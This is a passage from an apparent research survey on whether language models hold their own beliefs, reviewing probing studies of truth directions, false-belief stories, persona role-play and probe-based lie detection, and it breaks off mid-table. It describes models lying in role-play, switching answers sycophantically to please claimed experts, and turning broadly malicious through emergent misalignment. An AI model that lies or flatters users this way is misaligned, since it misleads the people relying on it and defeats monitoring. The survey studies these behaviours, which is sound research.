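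### What the changes show

The probe's scores may change because the conversation has changed what the question means, even if the model's beliefs haven't changed. After a long conversation in which the chatbot claims to be conscious, "Do you experience qualia?" could be a question about that character, just as "Is a winged horse alive?" could be a question about a story. Alternatively, the new text may differ so much from the training text that the probe no longer measures what it did before.

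Schouten and colleagues' results show that this last problem is real. Random characters give a model no reason to change its belief about New York, and they don't change the question. But unreliable probes don't explain all of the results. When the researchers moved the premises' representations along the truth direction, the scores for related answers changed as expected, by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore uses something along that direction when it relates one statement to another. This could be belief or a temporary assumption about what follows if the premises are true.

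The probe probably didn't break down completely, because its scores for general facts in Gemma stayed stable. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly for its performance on general facts in these same conversations, which slightly weakens this evidence, but the effect appeared across most of the later layers. The stories had only a weak effect, which suggests that a long text about a strange subject isn't enough to reverse the scores. A probe could still fail on just the subject under discussion. Training it on opposite day makes it robust to one kind of reversal, but not to every difference between truth and the expected answer.

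The switching in the scripted argument counts against the idea that the conversation gave the model one lasting view. The model may hold a separate belief for each speaker, but the switching could equally occur because the question changes, since "you" refers to a different speaker each time. In the chakra conversation, questions about chakras rather than the chatbot avoid this problem, though the user could still seem to be asking for an answer in character. An experimenter could check by asking explicitly what is true outside the conversation. If the scores then returned to normal, the question had changed, but if they stayed reversed, a change of belief or a faulty probe would be the better explanation.

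### One store for every persona

Someone who thinks that a model has its own beliefs can accept nearly all of these results. Novelists can use what they know about astronomy to write characters who disagree about it. Likewise, a model could keep one store of information and use it differently for each persona. In an example from Andreas, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who has never seen objects fall in a vacuum. It had Pat predict that a bowling ball would land before a leaf, then added that Pat was wrong, so the same passage includes both the character's mistake and the correct physics.

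Joshi and colleagues trained probes on one of their arithmetic networks, just before it answered, to recover both the true and the false result for an operation that the network had not seen those agents use. The probes recovered the true result 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96%, whichever kind of agent was answering. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached 45–48% and 24–25%. This is some evidence that the network computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent.

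This result supports the idea of a shared store, but it doesn't show whose beliefs the store contains. The false answer was nearly as easy to recover as the true one, and nothing marked either as the network's own. Showing that a large model has its own beliefs would require finding an asymmetry between its default answers and those of its characters.

The one-store reply predicts that the default answer remains in the activations while the model plays someone who denies it. A probe trained on enough different roles should be able to recover that answer, even if a probe trained only on plain facts can't. The character's answer should be readable mainly when the prompt calls for that character. Changing a stored fact should also affect many personas at once. If researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a pirate, a physicist and the assistant should all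 place it there, unless the role specified otherwise. If beliefs belong to separate personas, the change could affect only the assistant. On that view, Copernicus's astronomy should also be no easier to recover while the model plays Aristotle than Aristotle's astronomy is while the model plays the assistant.

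## How many truth directions a model has

Burns's plan for finding a model's own belief works only if the model has few enough truth-like features for researchers to list and check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, but had little evidence for this. Later studies have mostly counted the directions along which true statements separate from false ones, rather than the features themselves. Because a feature can spread over several directions or share a direction with other features, these counts are only indirect evidence of how many truth-like features a model has.

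### Statements and their opposites

When Marks and Tegmark plotted several sets of statements on the same principal components, the axes separating true from false often, but not always, lined up. In LLaMA-2-13B, the first principal component of sentences about cities also separated true from false statements on quite different subjects. But in the same model, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". The 7B model grouped these sentences by words such as "eighty" instead of by truth, while in the 70B model the direction from false to true was the same for both kinds.

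Marks and Tegmark explain the mismatches by supposing that a model represents two features. One is truth, which correlates with the "true" label in every dataset. The other correlates positively with the label in one dataset and negatively in another. For cities and their negations, this second feature could be how closely two names are associated. The picture depends on which feature varies more. They suggest that larger models and later layers represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

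A probe trained on both kinds of comparison can't rely on a feature that reverses between them. In the two larger models, such probes were more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations. The likelihood of the text doesn't explain this accuracy well, because probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the likely statements were mostly false. Probes trained on only one kind of comparison were less accurate on average across the other datasets, even though most sentences in those datasets didn't resemble comparisons.

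### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ *μ* + *τ*·*t*_G + *τ*·*p*·*t*_P

Here *μ* is the average activation for the dataset, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is the statement's polarity, +1 if it affirms something and −1 if it contains "not". The general direction *t*_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

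The formula explains why probes often fail on negations. Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. Whether a probe along the first of these directions also works on negations depends on the product

(*t*_G + *t*_P)·(*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

If *t*_G is longer than *t*_P, the probe transfers to negated statements. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if *t*_P is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones.

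Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using statements on six topics. Along *t*_G, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98, whether they were affirmative or negated. To count the truth-related directions, they averaged out the variation unrelated to truth and ran PCA on the rest. Two components explained over 60% of the remaining variance, though only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding compound sentences and German translations produced no prominent third component, and the same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models.

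They claim only that truth occupies at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it failed on other topics. When they added sentences joined by "and" to its training data, it also worked on compound sentences about other topics. The activations therefore contained more truth-like directions, some specific to one topic and some shared across topics.

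Whether a model has two truth directions also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 0.38 and *t*_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, *t*_G explained more than *t*_P, whose share then shrank. By the formula, *t*_P's larger share in early layers explains why probes for plain city sentences gave reversed scores on negations there. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where city sentences and their negations separated in opposite directions at first, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property.

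Bürger and colleagues also tested whether their probe could detect lies in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites and tells a buyer that he knows of no bugs. Their method, which combines *t*_G with a correction for polarity, correctly classified about 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply follow the model's output. But the agent knows about the termites, so his belief matches the facts of the scenario, and the test can't show which of the two the probe tracks.

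### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Statements about cities and translations are a narrow sample of what can be true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
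| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and took its answers as its true beliefs. They then asked again, this time with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise, for example as a Stanford physics professor, and favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and each switch in the dataset counts as a lie. For comparison, they kept the same question and user but had the user favour the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

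For the other kind, expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so they label it a lie.

Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. They also transferred well among the five kinds of truth, with an AUROC of 0.99 when trained on definitional statements and tested on empirical ones. But the probes for the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain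 often fails to find it.

These probes transfer well to fiction, which literal truth about the world can't explain. Frodo doesn't exist, yet a probe scores the claim that he carried the Ring higher than a claim that contradicts the book. The probe must respond to truth within the story or to something correlated with it, such as what readers generally accept. It could still be detecting belief, since the model could believe that the book says this, but it doesn't distinguish facts from accepted fiction.

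The joint probe is harder to interpret as a detector of belief about the world. Under the dishonest prompt, it has to score "Paris is in Japan" as honest and "Paris is in France" as a lie, the reverse of its scores without the prompt. Its direction might represent whether the statement fits the instructions, or the exclusive-or of truth and the instruction to be dishonest. A direction found this way can therefore be general because it depends on the context.

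The sycophancy labels raise a different problem, because the model may have changed its belief when it changed its answer, as a student might after a physics professor disagrees with her. The model switched less often when it was confident and when its original answer was correct, which one would also expect if it were weighing an expert's testimony. If its belief did change, a truth probe that scored the new answer as true would be right, and a probe trained to classify that answer as a lie would have to detect something other than lying.

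Post-training also affected these results. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, alignment fell in the same way only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The researchers suggest that this change in geometry might explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show which causes which.

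### Why some probes transfer

Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine close to zero, including pairs that transferred well, so counting nearly perpendicular probes as separate features would greatly overcount them. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), so it is a better guide to which probes detect the same feature.

Researchers can't use the measure to anticipate a new kind of lie, though, because computing it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain. The measure explains why a probe succeeds or fails in that domain, but researchers could use the same labels to train a better probe.

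### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked well across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model hides insider trading. After removing these directions and others that several domains shared, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own domain, but most were close to chance on the others.

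Five perpendicular directions can come from fewer than five features. Suppose one feature shifts the activations along a direction *m*, and a probe tilts 30° away from *m* to avoid other sources of variation. Removing the probe's direction leaves half (sin 30°) of the original gap between true and false statements. The next probe can find this remainder, which looks like a second truth direction but comes from the same feature. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not an ideal way to erase a concept.

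They also used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. They erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while the others still worked on their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the other domains. A simple model fitted to these results assigned the most capacity to groups of directions shared by three to six domains. This suggests that the language model has multiple, overlapping truth directions, although the estimate depends on the fitted model's assumption that each shared group adds separately to a probe's performance.

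The steering results mentioned earlier are stronger evidence that the model uses the specific directions than that it uses the general one, though the effects were small. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B along the specific directions raised the ratio of a correct answer's probability to an incorrect answer's by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the incorrect one more so.

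Ying and colleagues point out that their general direction mixes facts with sycophancy, but the test covers only facts. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction might be a blend of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model doesn't use. If so, it would be useful for monitoring but would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief help produce the model's output.

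### When the model has to work out the answer

The statements about cities all test facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues made the task harder by asking the model to combine facts or do arithmetic, while keeping the subject the same within each group of tasks. For simple facts, probes in Llama 3.1 8B were almost perfect from about layer 4. For arithmetic and counting, true and false statements became separable only in much later layers, and a probe for sums with one operation reached only about 0.65 at layer 12. Searching only one early layer would therefore miss truth directions that appear in later layers.

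The table shows how far the directions transferred at layer 25.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Simple and compound city facts | 0.96 |
| The same, with a question about correctness | Simple and compound city facts | 1.00 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

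The transfer from sums to cities is some of the better evidence for a general direction, because "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France" share little wording or subject matter. The counting results are evidence of its limits. A model can check two cities by comparing two facts, but performance dropped sharply once the list had three. The AUROC of 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about the correct count, which the probe from the easier task mostly missed.

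The results on multi-step arithmetic are less informative. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we don't know whether a model had worked out that "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true by the end of the sentence. If it hadn't, it had no belief for a probe to find. They also probed only the last token and tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

Asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the directions, but the wording of the question mattered little. Asking whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE" gave similar directions. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence, "Green table running bright", also changed the directions, although by less. The model is unlikely to have a separate notion of truth for text that follows nonsense, so some of the extra directions probably reflect how the prompt changes the activations around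 the same feature.

### What becomes of the short list

In these results, the number of truth directions depends on the layer, the task, the prompt and the method, which counts against a single, easily found direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) avoids a fixed count by treating truth as a cone, the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. But the paper trains on the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers, so its cone could represent the model's output instead of its belief.

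Burns's plan could still work if a model had many truth directions. Suppose a model represents its own belief and human opinion along separate directions in each of ten subjects. If a general direction links each set of ten, researchers only have to choose between the two sets, which takes 1 bit. If nothing links them, researchers have to choose separately in each subject, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and takes 10 bits. Burns thought even 10 bits would make little difference. The plan would be less likely to work if there were hundreds of unlinked subjects, or if researchers couldn't find the directions for a new subject without labels.

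The evidence supports Burns least on the question of labels. Ying and colleagues found their general direction by training on labelled examples from every domain, including those to which other probes failed to transfer. Nobody can label examples for questions whose answers people don't know. Probes trained on short lists of cities also failed to transfer to longer ones, which suggests that labels for easy questions may not be enough.

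These counts also don't show how many believers a model represents, because most people, and most characters, would accept nearly all the statements in the five kinds of truth. Marks and Tegmark say that their own statements can't separate truth from what is commonly believed. This problem affects both specific and general directions. A direction that works only for geography could represent the model's beliefs about geography or common beliefs about it, and a direction that works everywhere could represent the model's beliefs in general or common beliefs in general. To count the features on Burns's list, researchers would have to use statements on which the candidate believers disagree and label each statement separately for every believer.

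## Whether a model stores its own beliefs differently from a character's

False-belief stories contain statements that two possible believers disagree about. In one, Evelyn sees a belt in a bathtub and leaves the room. Owen then moves the belt into an envelope. Evelyn should still think the belt is in the bathtub. Psychologists use these stories to test whether people can keep track of someone else's mistaken belief. Researchers have given them to language models to look for an internal difference between what a character believes and what the model itself takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues listed such a difference among the findings that would change their minds.

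### Reading two viewpoints from one story

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories in two versions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version. They ended each story with a statement, in this case about the pitcher, and labelled it from the character's viewpoint and from that of an all-knowing observer, which they call the oracle.

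| Noor sees the swap | Statement about the pitcher | True for the observer | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Probes on many heads could identify the observer's view, the best with 97.8% accuracy. On the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did better, the best reaching 78.3%. Probes trained to identify both views at once reached 79.0%, where guessing would give 25%.

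The gap between 97.8% and 78.3% doesn't show that the model stores the two views differently. As the table shows, the character's label is the same as the observer's if she saw the change and the opposite if she didn't. This makes it an exclusive-or, like the one in the banana experiment, and so harder for a linear probe to find. A photograph of the pitcher taken before the swap would have the same structure, since it would still show oat milk. If the photograph's contents could be read from the same heads, those heads would be tracking outdated information in general, not beliefs.

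Zhu and colleagues then altered the activations of the most accurate heads while Mistral answered questions about what the character believed. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on each version of the stories and the share of stories where it got both versions right.

| Direction of the change | Character saw the event | Character missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 33% | 31% |
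| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the observer" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without intervention, Mistral usually gave the actual state as the character's belief, even when she had missed the change. Weakening the observer's view helped, but strengthening the character's view alone did not. This suggests that the model uses the observer's view by default and has to suppress it to report someone else's belief.

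The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, were less convincing. The combined direction raised accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character had missed the event, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when she had seen it. The model got both versions right in 38% of stories, up from 37%. In nearly all the others it got exactly one version right, which usually means it gave the same answer to both. The intervention probably pushed its answers towards the earlier state without making it better at tracking who had seen what.

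The directions did carry over to other stories. Applying Mistral's directions to a separate benchmark, which includes the belt story, raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8% to 71.0%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also found heads that revealed both viewpoints in a model that processes video.

The evidence is mixed on whether the two views form at different depths in the network. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that the observer's view appeared in the earliest layers and the character's at intermediate depth, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). In Mistral, however, the best heads for the character were in layer 10 and the best for the observer were in layers 13 to 15. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found that statements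 matching a political, ethical or personality type separated from non-matching ones mainly in the last third of the layers. But those statements mostly express attitudes, and the study didn't compare them with the model's own views.

### Whose view the observer has

Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's view as the model's own belief, because the model has read the whole story, including the swap. The default in Mistral's answers fits this interpretation. But Noor's pitcher is fictional, so the model has no belief about a real pitcher. At most, it believes, as a reader would, that the pitcher contains almond milk in the story.

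The observer could equally be the narrator, whose viewpoint is one more in the text, or it may not be a believer at all. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about beliefs, classifies the facts of a story as "order 0", without attributing them to any character, and a character's beliefs as "order 1".

A story that contradicts the model's training would help separate these possibilities. Suppose France moves its capital to Lyon in a story while Noor is at sea, so she still thinks it is Paris. The observer's answer is Lyon, while Noor's mistaken belief matches what the model learned about the real world. If a probe for the observer's view scored "The capital of France is Lyon" as true, it would be tracking what is true in the story. The stories about pitchers and belts can't test this because the model has no prior knowledge of their contents.

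### How a model looks up a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a model finds a character's belief when someone asks about it. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Carla knows what is in the cup but not what is in the bottle. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, and used questions it answered correctly. For "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", they describe the following process:

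1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs. For characters and objects, they appear in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which by layers 33 to 38 carries a record that the second character and the second object belong with the second drink.
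3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them to the record at "coffee" and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that mark to find the word "coffee" and outputs it.

To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues prepared another story with different drinks and the characters in reverse order, so that the correct answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the activations at the last token of that prompt into the original run. The model answered "tea" when they did this after layer 56, but "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52. Beer was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer in either story, which is good evidence that the middle layers carried only the position of the answer.

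If the prompt adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model also forms what Prakash and colleagues call a visibility ID at that sentence. In layers 24 to 31, it uses this ID to retrieve information about Carla while processing the question about Bob. It can then answer "coffee" for the cup, where it would otherwise answer "unknown". The researchers couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves, but their results are consistent with it being Carla's ordering ID.

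The model apparently stores who did what and works out Carla's belief when the question arrives, rather than keeping a finished list of her beliefs. Models keep track of objects and their properties in much the same way, so the process isn't specific to belief. It also has no step where the model marks a belief as its own. The main experiments couldn't have revealed much about such a mark, because the characters in their stories are ignorant rather than mistaken. However, Prakash and colleagues found a similar mechanism in the dataset with Noor's story, where characters hold false beliefs.

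### One slot for belief and reality

Steele and colleagues made the most direct comparison by putting a false belief and the truth into one prompt: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers searched for a small set of directions along which copying the activations from another prompt would change the color the model gave.

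Directions chosen to control Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, with an effect 87–95% as large in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model stores both colors in the same kind of "slot", which has no label for belief or reality. The model mostly used the same slot for beliefs stated in the prompt and beliefs it had to infer from what a character saw.

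A second set of directions, which the researchers call a router, determined at the end of the question whether the model gave Anna's color or the real one. They took the router's activations from a prompt about someone's belief, which involved a different object and color, and copied them into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real color. The model switched to Anna's color for the cup in every case and never gave the color from the other prompt, so the router selects a viewpoint but doesn't supply the answer.

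The models have a separate router for reality, almost perpendicular to the one for belief. When Steele and colleagues removed it from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about reality fell from 100% to 2%. This suggests that the model has to select reality as it would any other viewpoint. But reality also seems to be the default, because the models gave the real color 75–100% of the time when the question began with just "The cup is". A model's own belief might be a default in the same way. However, a plain sentence normally states a fact, so the default could also come from how people write.

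A probe can still find a label even if the slot doesn't contain one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the color words distinguished those in the clause about Anna's belief from those in the clause about reality with 100% accuracy. It did so from the first layer on, so it may have been detecting little more than the nearby words "believes" and "in reality". A probe for the model's own beliefs could likewise find a label that the model doesn't use to choose its answer.

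These experiments used a few sentence templates, and one check on side effects failed in the Qwen models. The researchers guarded against shortcuts that have inflated models' scores on false-belief tests. For instance, they varied the order of the clauses because one 3-billion-parameter model scored 87% on a related task but depended heavily on which event came last. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

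### When networks keep agents apart

A network can also learn arrangements other than a shared slot. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that responded to each other. To predict what came next, a network had to estimate each agent's hidden state.

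One way would be to assign a probability to every combination of the agents' states. Suppose the first agent has three possible states and the second has six, counting its pending action. The 18 combinations require 17 numbers, because the last probability follows from the rest. Tracking the agents separately takes only 2 + 5 = 7 numbers. As more agents are added, the count grows exponentially with the first method and linearly with the second.

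The networks learned the less demanding method and kept the estimates in separate subspaces. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the estimate for one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied, though they couldn't effectively steer some other pairs of agents.

The estimates that the paper calls beliefs about the agents are the network's beliefs, not the agents'. The result shows that a network can separate its information about different agents when that saves space. But no agent was wrong about a fact that the network represented correctly, so the experiment didn't test whether a network separates its own belief about a fact from someone else's.

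### Facts the model learned in training

A test of beliefs about the world has to use facts that the model knows before it reads the prompt. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments, which a system of AI agents designed and ran. A prompt might state that James believes antibiotics treat malaria, then ask either what treats malaria or what James believes. Models sometimes gave James's belief when asked about reality, or the true answer when asked what James believes.

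In Pythia-1B, a small model, different attention heads mattered for answering what a character believed and what the facts were. Disabling one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on what the character believed from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts was still 71%. Disabling three heads in later layers reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the character's belief to 100%. Disabling random heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues report similar heads in OLMo and call the two groups "attributed-belief" and "personal-belief" heads.

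This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding separate machinery for a model's own beliefs. But the character's answer was always in the prompt, while the model had to recall the real answer from training. The head in layer 4 might just copy an answer from the prompt, while the later heads recall facts. That would explain why disabling the later heads made the model perfect at reporting James's belief, since it could no longer recall a competing answer. It would also fit with the model learning to report characters' beliefs early in training and to hold on to the facts later.

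Two changes to the prompts would help separate copying from attribution. One is to state a falsehood without attributing it to anybody. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with prompts such as "George Auriol worked in London", followed by a question about where he worked, to which the answer from training is Paris. If disabling the layer 4 head made the model less likely to answer "London", the head would be copying from the prompt whether or not the claim belonged to a character. The other change is to ask about a belief that the prompt doesn't mention, such as what Aristotle thought about the Earth's motion. The model would then have to recall someone else's belief from training, and the "personal-belief" heads should matter only if their function is recall.

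Even then, an answer of "London" would be ambiguous, because the model might have accepted the claim about Auriol or might only be role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context can easily change a model's beliefs, but models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

Most of the evidence therefore concerns beliefs about a story. The experiments on world knowledge used small models and don't yet separate whose belief it is from where the answer is stored. In both kinds of study, the model reports on the character from the outside and never speaks as Noor or James. Sturgeon and colleagues examine the case where a model plays a character, such as Aristotle, and gives his belief as its own answer.

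## Whether the truth stays readable while the model plays a role

If a model keeps one store of information for all its characters, a probe trained on its honest answers should still recover those answers while the model plays someone who would deny them. The probe's output should instead start to match the character's answers if belief belongs to the character. Researchers have looked for this difference in models trained to make mistakes on cue, models playing historical figures, and models told to lie.

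### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. Bob's errors follow rules that are wrong but not absurd. For example, he counts a city as northern if its longitude is greater than zero, and a review as positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

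The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts to predict her answers. Her answers are both the truth and what the model is about to output, so the training doesn't determine which of the two a probe will follow on Bob's prompts. The table lists three ways the model could store its answers and the result each would produce on questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

| What the activations contain | AUROC of Alice's probe on Bob's prompts |
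|---|---|
| One direction for the truth, shared by both contexts | Near 1 |
| One direction for whatever the model is about to answer | Near 0 |
| Separate, unrelated directions for the truth in each context | Near 0.5 |

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues measure this much as Garg does, by the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a probe recovers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his own prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87,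 so that probe recovered about 75% of the gap.

Probes trained on Bob's prompts with the correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions in the final layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. Learning to answer wrongly had therefore not removed the right answer from the model's activations, even just before the output.

The right answer was present in the activations even though some of Bob's rules don't require it. A model can check a city's longitude without working out which hemisphere the city is in, yet on that dataset an ordinary logistic regression probe recovered 90% of the gap on hard questions. The correct reply to the prompt, "Does Bob think that [city] is in the Northern hemisphere?", is whatever Bob mistakenly thinks, so the probe must have been detecting where the city is, not whether the coming reply was correct. Light training also doesn't explain the result.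 Most of the models learned Bob's errors through a small set of added weights, but when the researchers retrained all the weights, the average recovery across methods in the harder test only fell from 56% to 53%.

Experiments on these models can't separate the model's own belief from plain fact, because Alice is always right. They also don't show that the truth has a special status. Probes trained on Bob's answers to his own prompts did not switch to Alice's answers on her prompts, so Bob's answer may also remain readable while the model answers as Alice. Similarly, the arithmetic networks of Joshi and colleagues computed both a true and a false result. Bob is also hardly a persona, since he is only a name attached to one rule.

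In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed the model's output on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe gets at least 95% of its best improvement over chance, measured on the context it was trained on. Choosing the layer with the highest score on Alice's prompts could instead select a probe that tracks the answer the model is about to give, and Alice's data would not reveal the mistake.

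CCS and a PCA-based method, neither of which needs labels, rarely switched to Bob's answers. If they did well on Alice's easy questions, they usually did well on Bob's hard ones too, which gives some support to Burns's idea that consistency favors features that hold across contexts. But both methods did worse when fitted on every prompt, including those nobody can check, although being able to use such prompts should be an advantage of needing no labels. The share recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for PCA, even though the researchers had used correct labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true". Both methods worked better when fitted on the easy, truthful examples, for which labels would have been available anyway.

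### Fifteen people from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues replaced Bob's single rule with characters who have a range of views. They used ten historical people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements of each kind in the table. The table's examples are the ones the paper gives for Darwin.

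| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is along the top row, where both kinds of statement are false by modern standards and cover similar topics, but the persona would accept only one. A probe unaffected by the persona should score both the same way.

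Sturgeon and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, which they changed in five ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.
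- Training on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior expresses malicious views on unrelated subjects.

When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, the model answered as the character 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, it did so only about half the time, mostly for the more famous characters.

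To compare models, the researchers rescaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. The "lift" is how far a false statement moves up this scale. They also tested behavior, using methods from research on facts implanted by training. They inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. Separately, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

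| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Lift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

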